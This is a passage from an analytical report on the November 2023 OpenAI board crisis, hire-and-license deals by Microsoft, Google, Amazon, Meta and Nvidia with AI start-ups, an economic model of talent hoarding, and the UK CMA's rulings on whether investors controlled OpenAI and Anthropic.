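The directors made things worse by not explaining themselves. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told them at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Shear, the second interim chief executive, then wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Fortune, 2023). This may have reassured people who feared that the board wanted to stop selling products, but it also ruled out the explanation that employees might have found easiest to connect with OpenAI's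 mission.

The board may have had little it could safely publish. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. A full explanation would have exposed Murati's part in the dismissal just as she was becoming the leading supporter of Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would help decide the outcome.

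The directors' preparation also had weaknesses. Lopatto reports that they had not let Altman or Brockman answer the accusations and had not asked investors or customers for their views. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not checked some of Murati's claims with the people involved, and he said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Better preparation might not have changed the employees' minds, but it would have given the directors more to tell them.

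Sutskever had also misjudged the staff. He said in the deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. When he changed sides on Monday, it was a serious loss for the board, because he was OpenAI's chief scientist and had written the main memo against Altman.

At the trial, Sutskever said of his reversal, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Observer reports that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He changed sides after Microsoft had made its offer and most employees had threatened to quit, so his reversal was probably in part a result of the offer rather than an entirely separate cause.

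Sutskever may have had a financial motive too. According to evidence unsealed in the Musk case, his vested shares were worth $4 billion when Altman was dismissed. He would have kept them even if he left, but their value would have fallen sharply if OpenAI had collapsed. He testified that on the Saturday after Altman's removal he was not worried about losing his equity. That testimony covers only that day, which was one day before Microsoft's public offer and two days before he signed the letter.

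The staff had other possible employers. Fortune (2023) reported on Monday that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, had offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. People at Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia advertised openings. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead said in InformationWeek's *Weekend OpenAI Drama Ends with Huge Microsoft Power Play* that he expected competitors to make "crazy, crazy offers".

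These offers could have drawn away all of OpenAI's staff without Microsoft's help, but they would probably have split up the team. Murati was worried enough about that to ask Nadella for public support on Monday. Under the assumptions used earlier, a board that feared Altman's control over the technology would have been less alarmed by a divided team than by one that kept working under him at Microsoft.

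Investors also pressed for Altman's return. During the crisis, the South China Morning Post reported that, according to people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, OpenAI's directors would have to resign and its governance would have to change. Microsoft was considering asking for a larger role on the board. It had held back for fear of regulators, but now thought a stable partnership was worth the risk.

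McCauley testified that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the previous leadership, according to People Matters. Nadella denied demanding it, and a message from Sunday night supports him. While Nadella was on a call with Murati, Altman asked her whether he was making progress, and she replied, "Satya is being diplomatic." This is compatible with both former directors' accounts, because Nadella could have made his preference clear without demanding anything. The offer to hire the staff would have put pressure on the board even if he had said nothing to the directors.

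### What would have happened without the offer

The jury in the Musk case decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict does not resolve this question.

The revolt would have begun without Microsoft. Researchers resigned on Friday, and employees had a letter ready by Sunday evening, as shown by Altman's question to Murati about whether the team should "send letter to board now". Microsoft made its public offer later that night. Some people at OpenAI may already have known about Microsoft's private plan, so it could have influenced the letter, but not the Friday resignations.

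The directors were also considering Altman's return before he received Microsoft's plan for the subsidiary on Saturday evening. On Sunday he told Murati that they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back, and that they had raised it themselves "as of yesterday morning". This is Altman's account, and he had an interest in believing it, but Murati did not dispute it in her reply. Altman had also told Nadella early on Saturday that he was on a call with the board.

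Those talks failed. On Sunday night the directors confirmed the dismissal and chose Shear, even though people had already resigned and D'Angelo had apparently heard from Altman and Nadella that they would prepare a "plan b". The early resignations and the prospect of losing Altman to Microsoft did not change the directors' minds. They gave way only after Microsoft made its offer public and, at almost the same time, nearly the whole staff threatened to accept it.

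They came so close together that the timing can't show which mattered more. Toner's testimony is the best evidence that the offer had an effect of its own. She was one of the people who had to change their minds, and she described the offer's influence on the board's reasoning as well as on the employees. But she was speaking more than two years later, and it may be easier for a former director to blame a powerful investor than a poorly prepared dismissal. She also said only that the offer changed the calculation, not that the board would otherwise have held out.

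Microsoft's offer probably strengthened the revolt and influenced at least one director. It is unclear whether the directors would have given in to the employees without the offer. They had resisted a smaller revolt for two days, but the letter had far more support than the earlier threats, and Sutskever might have signed it anyway to save the company. Messages among Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo from that Monday and Tuesday would be better evidence than anyone's later testimony.

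Altman returned before employees had to choose, so nobody can establish how many would have gone to Microsoft or whether Microsoft would have spent the full $25 billion. Neither answer would settle why the board gave in, since the directors had to act on what they believed on Tuesday.

The effect of Microsoft's licence is harder to isolate. Salesforce made an offer on the same Monday and also promised to match pay and equity, but it had no comparable rights to OpenAI's technology. Toner named only Microsoft's offer as a reason for the board's change of mind. However, the licence was not the only difference between the two offers. Salesforce's was aimed at researchers who had already resigned, and Altman was not going there with them. Microsoft's offer would probably have worried the directors more even without the licence.

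## Hiring a team and licensing its technology without buying the company

Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 but never had to employ them. Four months later, it hired almost everyone at another AI company, Inflection, and paid Inflection for a licence to its technology. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar deals, the most expensive of which cost $20 billion.

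In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and main researchers and pays to license its technology. The start-up still owns the technology and continues operating with its remaining staff. Lawyers often call this a reverse acquihire. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that in an ordinary acquihire, the large company buys the whole start-up, mainly to get its employees.

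In ordinary recruitment, each person gets an offer, and their old employer is not involved and receives nothing. In a hire-and-license deal, the start-up signs a contract and its shareholders usually share in the payment. In a takeover, the buyer also gets the start-up's customers, debts and lawsuits, and may have to notify the American authorities in advance. The FTC does not require notice for hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence, whatever the price, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

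Microsoft's plan for OpenAI in November 2023 fits none of these descriptions, because OpenAI's board had not agreed to it, as far as is known it included no payment to OpenAI, and Microsoft never carried it out.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion. The company raised about $1.5 billion, including $1.3 billion in a 2023 round that valued it at $4 billion. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, so he had interests on both sides of the deal.

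The most detailed account of the terms is in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA blacked out the sums, but journalists had already reported most of them.

Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024 that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of a division called Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

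Microsoft also signed four agreements with Inflection:

- The licence let Microsoft use Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of signing and sell its models on Azure. Microsoft paid $620 million for this, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Inflection could still license the same technology to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring, in return for about $30 million.
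- Microsoft enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. Maginative puts the renegotiated credit line at $140 million.
- Microsoft promised to lend back some of the employees it had just hired, so that they could give Inflection technical support for a while.

Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft took no shares in Inflection as part of the deal. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, its users or its brand. om.co's *Microsoft’s Brazen AI Inflection* (2024) instead called the licence fee a way around Washington's hostility to large technology companies buying start-ups. According to Siegler, Microsoft paid for the licence partly because Inflection's investors might otherwise have sued if the start-up's former employees built similar AI at Microsoft.

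Inflection used the fee to help repay its investors. Maginative reports that those in the first large round would get 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. If these multiples applied to the full $1.5 billion, investors would have received about $1.7 billion, far more than the $650 million Microsoft paid. The rest may have come from Inflection's remaining cash, since Siegler notes that it still had a lot. The multiples may also have applied to only some investors, or included the value of shares they kept.

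Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running but announced in August 2024 that it would limit how many messages people could send. Fridman (2026) argues in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that the deal affected competition in nearly the same way as an ordinary acquisition, because Microsoft took over Inflection's old mission while Inflection moved to a different business. The CMA also found that the team could continue its earlier plans inside Microsoft. The regulator treated the deal as a merger but allowed it.

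### Deals by Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia

The next five deals involved start-ups in several parts of the industry. Adept built AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and Character.AI ran a chatbot service. Windsurf made a tool for writing software, Scale AI prepared training data, and Groq designed chips.

Details of the first three deals come mainly from the South Korean journalist 이's *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’*. Details of the Groq deal come mainly from Dina (2026), *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, and those of the Scale AI deal from Asianet Newsable and Analysis Group. "Not stated" marks terms missing from these sources.

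| Buyer and start-up | Date | Price | People who moved | Licence | Buyer's shares in the start-up | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | Not stated | Co-founder David Luan and some researchers | Agent technology, models and some data | Not stated | Stayed independent, selling to businesses |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | Not stated | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some researchers | Language-model technology, non-exclusive | None, according to Google | Stayed independent |
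| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | Not stated | Chief executive Alexandr Wang | Not stated | 49%, bought in the deal | Stayed a separate company |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and core researchers | Some technology, non-exclusive | None | Cognition, a competitor, agreed to buy it three days later |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross and top engineers | Chip technology, non-exclusive | Invested in a later funding round | Stayed independent under new leaders |

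The Scale AI deal fits the definition least well, because Meta bought almost half of the company. Lawyers usually group it with the others because Meta also recruited the chief executive without taking over the whole business.

Accounts of how many people left Groq differ. Dina mentions its top engineers, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* reports that Nvidia took the founders and most of the staff. Groq lost a lot of its value. In August 2026, eight months after Nvidia paid $20 billion for the licence and the people, investors valued what was left at $3.5 billion.

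Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed some of its technology, while Cognition bought the company, including its product, brand, customers, intellectual property and remaining employees. Cognition therefore owned technology that its competitor Google was allowed to use.

### The large deals of 2026

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the model-building software of Poolside, an AI coding start-up. Nvidia would also offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees and invest another $1 billion in the company. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. That description fits this deal better than most similar ones, because all three founders are staying at Poolside. According to Dina, Nvidia had already made similar arrangements with Groq and, for about $900 million, with the hardware company Enfabrica.

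Nvidia's $1 billion investment valued Poolside at $12 billion before the new money, which would give Nvidia about 7.7% of the company. This suggests Poolside kept much more of its value than Groq did, although the $12 billion may include some of the licence fee. Poolside plans to pass all $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

Google was also in talks in August about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a start-up of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). That would be at least $43 million per employee. Nvidia's licence fee comes to $55 million for each job offer at Poolside, compared with about $9 million per employee at Inflection. These figures include the price of the technology, and at Poolside the money goes to investors, so they are not salaries.

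In November, Amazon announced a deal with Decart, whose software helps AI models run efficiently on different makes of chip. Amazon will hire the three founders and the researchers, but it is buying the technology outright, so this isn't strictly a hire-and-license deal. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the deal was still waiting for regulatory clearance at the end of the month. Amazon has not disclosed the price, but Mint's *Can Amazon’s Trainium chips reduce its dependence on Nvidia?* cites Bloomberg's figure of about $7.5 billion.

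### What the deals show about November 2023

A large company can take over a team within days. Windsurf had been discussing a $3 billion sale to OpenAI, and when those talks failed, its leaders and core researchers moved to Google almost at once. The preparation may have taken longer, but the CMA blacked out the dates of Microsoft's negotiations with Inflection. These teams were much smaller than OpenAI's staff, but the deals make Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire them look more practical than it might have seemed to OpenAI's directors at the time.

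The big difference is that the start-ups agreed, whereas OpenAI's board would have lost its staff against its wishes. Inflection's board accepted the departures, and its shareholders promised not to sue. Microsoft already had a licence from OpenAI but would have had no such promise, so it might have faced a lawsuit.

A board may agree to such a deal because it has no good alternative. The CMA's partly redacted account of Inflection's decision describes something Suleyman wanted to do, after which the company decided that the deal was right. If a founder wants to leave and most of the team will follow, the board can either accept payment or keep a company with few staff. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, but nobody had offered to pay OpenAI.

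Inflection's and Poolside's investors shared in the licence fees, while Microsoft's money for OpenAI's team would have gone to the employees. OpenAI's other investors would have received nothing from that plan, which gave them a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI.

A company can hire a lab's team and license its technology without already being an investor in the lab. Microsoft was already an investor in both OpenAI and Inflection, but Google took no stake in Windsurf and says it has none in Character.AI. The accounts of the Adept, Scale AI and Groq deals mention no earlier investments, though there may have been some. Amazon's earlier connection to Decart was commercial, as the two companies had worked together on Amazon's chips since 2025. So the power to hire away a lab's team comes mainly from having money and computers.

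### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

A company might hire a team mainly to keep a competitor from getting it. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised this concern, according to Mondaq. When a firm employs people who would be more productive elsewhere, economists call it talent hoarding. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) models when this would be profitable.

In the model, two equal firms compete in one market and a start-up works in a different one, so neither firm can be trying to eliminate a future competitor by buying it. Each firm can buy the start-up, close it and use its employees in its own business. The employees may be a good or poor match for a firm, and each firm knows only about its own match. The buyer earns more than the two companies earned in total before the purchase if the match is good, and less if it is poor. A purchase can also reduce the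 other firm's profit, and the reduction is largest when the match is good.

The first firm to discover the start-up bids before the other firm. It offers the lowest price the start-up will accept, which is the profit the start-up would make on its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 20. The first firm is a poor match, so buying the start-up would raise its profit only to 110. After paying the price of 20 it would have 90, which is 10 less than if nobody bought the start-up. But if it doesn't buy, the second firm may turn out to be a good match and buy the start-up, which would reduce the first firm's profit to 70.

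Let λ be the chance that the second firm is a good match. If the first firm waits, it can expect 70λ + 100(1 − λ), or 100 − 30λ. Buying is better when this is less than 90, which happens when λ is above one third. At λ = 50%, for example, waiting is worth only 85, so the firm makes a purchase that loses money in order to avoid a larger expected loss. In general, a poorly matched firm will buy if:

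λ ≥ (loss on the purchase itself) ÷ (loss if a well-matched rival buys)

In this example, that is 10 ÷ 30. Hoarding is therefore more likely when the start-up is cheap and the competitor would benefit greatly from hiring its people.

Consumers lose the start-up's product, but they gain if the buyer becomes more efficient and passes on some of the benefit. Suppose their total benefit is 120 while the start-up is independent, 130 after a purchase by a well-matched firm and 105 after a purchase by a poorly matched one. If λ is below one third, only well-matched firms buy, so the purchases help consumers. Above one third, the first firm always buys, and consumers can expect 105 + 25λ, which is less than 120 until λ reaches 60%. A ban would therefore help consumers only when λ is between one third and 60%, and a regulator is unlikely to know λ that precisely.

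These results hold for a product of moderate value to consumers. Every purchase harms consumers if they benefit greatly from the start-up's product, and helps them if they get almost nothing from it.

Benkert and colleagues also predict that talent hoarding makes employment more volatile. Firms that hoard talent hire more people, and under some conditions they also lay off more in a recession, because their competitors can't use those workers either and there is no longer a need to keep them away. This may have contributed to the technology industry's layoffs in 2022, though many other things changed that year.

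As in the model, Nadella had a reason to pay for OpenAI's team even if hiring it was unprofitable in itself, because he wanted to keep its people away from competitors. But the hiring would have been hoarding only if the employees could have been more productive elsewhere, and by then it was uncertain whether they could stay together at OpenAI.

The model fits the recent AI deals less well because it is meant for young, obscure start-ups that one firm finds before the others. Hoarding is less common in the model if both firms can bid at once or if the start-up can bargain for a high price. Windsurf was already negotiating with OpenAI when Google became interested, and Groq's $20 billion deal suggests it had a strong bargaining position. The buyers also seem to have put their new employees to work. Suleyman took charge of Copilot and other Microsoft products, and the Windsurf team began working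 on programming tools for Google's Gemini models.

Other features of the AI industry make hoarding more likely. The model predicts more hoarding when a dominant firm faces a challenger than when many firms compete. The model may also understate the harm, because it leaves out competition between the buyer and the start-up, and several of these start-ups competed with their buyers.

A non-exclusive licence lets the start-up offer the same technology to the buyer's competitors. But in a letter about the Groq deal, quoted by HSF Kramer, the American senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that the licence becomes less valuable to other companies when the people who kept the technology up to date have left. In the model too, a buyer can resell technology but not people. Being able to resell the technology even encourages hoarding, because it reduces the cost of buying the start-up.

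Benkert and colleagues also considered a firm that buys only part of the start-up. Owning a share of the profits does not keep the team from a competitor. If the stake also gives the firm a chance to block a sale, it can be a cheaper alternative to hiring everyone. Microsoft had this kind of protection through its right to block a merger at OpenAI, but that right could not stop Google or xAI from recruiting OpenAI's employees directly.

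### The case for allowing these deals

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* argues that concern about these deals "looks misplaced". Benkert and colleagues are more cautious, but conclude that it is an open question whether stricter scrutiny would do more good than harm.

One argument in favour of these deals is that investors get their money back, which normally requires selling the start-up or listing it on the stock market. *No Exit*, by the law professors Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), observes that stricter merger enforcement under the Biden administration did not lead more start-ups to list their shares. An investor who can't sell a company to a large buyer may therefore have no good alternative, and investors who expect to be unable to sell have less reason to fund the next start-up. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, has said that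 companies turned to these deals because of that administration's aggressive enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable.

The employees left behind may do less well. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warned that people will be less willing to risk joining a start-up if only the founders and a few key colleagues profit from such a deal. Investors' returns alone are therefore weak evidence of whether these deals encourage new companies.

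Supporters also say that the deals rescue people and technology from failing companies. This argument fits Inflection fairly well. Pi was about as capable as many competing chatbots, but the CMA found that Inflection had struggled to keep and add users and would have had great difficulty carrying out its plans. Microsoft had the money to let the team continue. The argument is weaker for Windsurf, which had annual revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers, and weaker still for a company that could charge $20 billion for a licence.

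Employees should be free to work where they like, and they may get more done at a company with more computers. Hiring a whole team also saves time, because its members already know how to work together. But critics object mainly to the contract between the two companies. *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, in the National Law Review, presents legal scholar David Wong's argument that the law could treat the team itself as an asset the buyer has acquired. Regulators could then examine the deal without stopping individual employees from changing jobs. If they blocked the buyer's payment, though, the team might still leave, and the start-up's investors and remaining staff would get nothing.

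## When the law treats influence as control

Competition authorities review mergers because a company that controls a competitor, supplier or customer may use that control to weaken competition. They therefore need to define control, and some definitions cover investors with few or no votes. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied its definition to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Elon Musk's lawsuit in California addressed Microsoft's power over OpenAI through charity law instead.

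### The British tests

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if two businesses come under common ownership or control. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a CMA decision, explains the three levels of control that British law recognises. An investor has *material influence* if it can significantly affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals. An investor has *de facto control* if it can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. A *controlling interest* is full legal control.

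The CMA can review each move an investor makes to a higher level of control. But there is no exact boundary between material influence and de facto control, so officials have to look at the whole relationship. They consider votes, board seats, loans, supply contracts and anything else that makes one company dependent on the other.

According to Willkie, an American law firm, a stake of 25% or more generally gives an investor material influence, and a smaller stake can do so when combined with something like a board seat. Weil, another law firm, notes that the CMA had spent several years testing how far material influence extends to minority shareholdings. The AI partnerships let the CMA consider whether contracts could have the same effect.

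The CMA can act on a deal that gives one business control of another only if the deal also meets one of two tests. Either the business that comes under control has UK turnover above a threshold, which was £70 million in the two Anthropic cases, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or becomes public, whichever is later.

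| Deal | Date of decision | Finding on control | Turnover or market share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft acquired part of Inflection's business | Share test met | A merger, which the CMA allowed |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Neither test met | Outside merger review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover test not met, share not decided | Outside merger review |
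| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High material influence, but no de facto control | Not decided | Outside merger review |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation on December 8, 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced Altman's return. It suspected that Microsoft's part in bringing him back might show that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become control.

Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because the CMA could no longer review influence that Microsoft had acquired so long ago. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft briefed CMA officials again in February 2023, after its $10 billion investment, and they decided that its level of influence had not changed. By the end of 2023,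 the CMA could act only if Microsoft's material influence had since become de facto control.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but it changed its position during the investigation. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these possible sources of pressure. The public version of the decision redacts what the inputs were. OpenAI was then preparing to restructure and needed Microsoft's approval, so it had a reason to want a regulator to take Microsoft's power seriously. The CMA had also collected internal documents from both companies, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

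According to the decision, the agreements of 2019 and 2021 allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements left the right out. A Microsoft director would not necessarily have saved Altman, since the four directors who dismissed him would still have been a majority on a board of seven. But they would have found it much harder to prepare the dismissal without Microsoft knowing.

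#### How the CMA weighed November 2023

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events surrounding Altman's dismissal. The board's reasons for dismissing him had nothing to do with Microsoft, which received less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Afterwards, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Its direct contact with the board was limited to very few exchanges between one Microsoft executive and one director.

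The CMA gave more weight to the job offers. It noted that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, had publicly confirmed on the morning of November 21 that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. OpenAI announced Altman's return that evening. The CMA wrote that without Microsoft's active support, Altman "may not have been reinstated". But OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board by organising the petition and threatening to resign.

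The CMA found that Microsoft had been consulted about the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and only after the old directors had agreed in principle to his return. It did not consider Microsoft's role decisive.

The evidence from the 2026 trial fits most of this account. Altman and Microsoft's executives did exchange text messages about candidates for the board, as the CMA had described, although the messages show the executives objecting to particular people. The CMA treated Microsoft's offer and the employees' threats as separate sources of pressure on the board, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had to decide, testified that the offer had made the threats more credible. If Toner is right, Microsoft's offer was responsible for some of the pressure that the CMA attributed to the employees.

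Her testimony might have led the CMA to describe Microsoft's role more strongly, but it probably would not have changed the result. The legal question was whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy when the CMA made its decision in March 2025. An investor might help reverse one decision in an emergency but still be unable to decide which products the company sells the following year.

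#### Influence over ordinary business

The CMA found clearer evidence of Microsoft's power in its everyday dealings with OpenAI. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, and its control of OpenAI's computing supply let it apply significant pressure. The documents behind these findings include a strategy paper that Microsoft's senior management prepared in August 2023, three months before Altman's dismissal, but the CMA redacted nearly all of these documents' contents.

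Microsoft also had some power over whom OpenAI could work with. Early in 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company instead built its own product using the service that OpenAI offers to all developers. The redactions make it hard to tell whether Microsoft stopped the collaboration or OpenAI had other reasons to drop it. OpenAI also talked with Apple about putting ChatGPT features into Apple's devices, and Microsoft appears to have been content for the two to make a deal.

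The CMA's decision also bears on Microsoft's veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request for approval. But OpenAI told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights to gain more influence while OpenAI was trying to restructure. The CMA redacted the name of the right, but it was probably the veto. The CMA classified the right as an ordinary protection for a financial investor, but added that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. An ordinary investor right can therefore give its holder considerable power when the other side needs a decision from it.

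#### Why this was not control

The CMA stopped short of finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which it could sell to Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024, it connected ChatGPT to Google's file storage service as well as to Microsoft's. It had also found new investors and persuaded Microsoft to let it get computing power from other providers.

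Several of these changes happened while the CMA was investigating. Microsoft gained a board observer's seat and later gave it up. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and others, and Microsoft also invested more. By January 2025, the nonprofit's board had grown to ten members. That same month, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI announced the Stargate data centre project.

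The CMA said it had relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. It did not say what it would have decided at the end of 2023, when OpenAI had no other supplier and the case for de facto control would have been stronger. A slow investigation can affect the result because it gives the parties time to change their relationship.

The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), its official case page, dates the formal launch of the inquiry to March 4, 2025 and the decision to the next day. Critics found this suspicious because the government was pressing regulators to support economic growth. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a British group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the industry had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s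 $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence for her claim, since officials had already been gathering documents for almost 15 months. Readers can't tell from the published reasoning whether political pressure affected a judgement so close to the boundary between influence and control.

The CMA decided that it had no power to review the partnership, and it said this did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns. Some news reports nevertheless described the outcome as a clearance.

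### Why hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger

Microsoft had invested in Inflection earlier, but it took no shares in the March 2024 deal, so the question was whether the deal had given it a business. British merger law applies to an "enterprise", meaning all or part of a business's activities. Buying equipment or recruiting people one by one does not normally count, because a company can expand that way without taking over another business.

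In a 2015 case about SeaFrance, a ferry company, the UK Supreme Court distinguished "bare assets" from a combination of assets that lets the buyer continue what the seller was doing. The CMA therefore considered whether the deal gave Microsoft more than it could have got by hiring similar people and licensing similar technology on the open market.

Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's staff and licensing its technology did not amount to acquiring its business. It said each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned its technology and its chatbot, Pi, and could license them to anyone. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued.

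The CMA looked at the deal as a whole. Almost the entire team had moved to Microsoft, and its members already had shared projects, priorities and ways of working. They could start on Microsoft's products immediately and continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI. AI technology also becomes outdated quickly unless people who understand it keep developing it, so the team was the core of the business. The CMA concluded that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough even without a licence, though the licence strengthened the case.

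The order of events also counted against Microsoft's account of the hires as separate individual choices. Inflection and its shareholders had to give up any claims over the hiring before Microsoft made its offers to the staff.

The deal still had to meet one of the size tests for a CMA review. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA used market share, measured by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's share was between 60% and 70%, including no more than 5 percentage points from Inflection's chatbot, Pi. Most of the rest of Microsoft's share came from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The CMA could no longer review that influence itself, but including OpenAI's products helped bring the Inflection deal within its review powers.

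The CMA found that this was a merger but allowed it. Pi had few British users, and competitors could easily have copied the features that made it unusual, such as its attention to users' emotions. Losing Inflection as an independent company would therefore have made little difference to competition.

The same reasoning would probably have covered Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and it meant to employ a whole team and have them continue their work. OpenAI's position in chatbots was also far stronger than Inflection's, so the CMA would have had much more reason to worry about competition. However, a CMA review could have taken months, and OpenAI's directors had to decide within days. The risk of a later objection made Microsoft's offer slightly less certain, but it did not help the board keep its staff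 that week.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA closed Amazon's case without deciding how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. Its *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and agreements on computing and on selling Anthropic's models. Amazon also gained the right to consult with Anthropic's management, advise it on significant business issues and raise concerns about them. The CMA said that these kinds of rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. It did not need to decide whether they did here, or how far, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and officials could find no product of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%.

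The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, after officials reviewed a large number of internal documents. Google's shares carried no votes, its notes would convert only into more non-voting shares, and it had no right to a board seat. To Anthropic's knowledge, none of the trustees who choose most of its directors had ever worked at Google. Google's agreements to supply computing and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive, so Anthropic could also deal with other cloud companies.

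Google had consultation rights like Amazon's, in a private side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. It accepted that consultation could in principle give an investor influence, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights. This makes each investor's right less distinctive, although Google was also a large supplier and might have received more attention than an investor who offered only money.

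Both decisions describe Anthropic in 2024, when it was much smaller. By the third quarter of 2026, its worldwide revenue had reached $17.0 billion, so its UK turnover would almost certainly pass the old threshold. But if Amazon had acquired material influence by 2024, the time limit might now prevent the CMA from reviewing it, as it did with Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. A later investment would permit a new review only if it gave Amazon a higher level of control. An investor that enters while a lab earns little can therefore keep its influence without ever facing a review.

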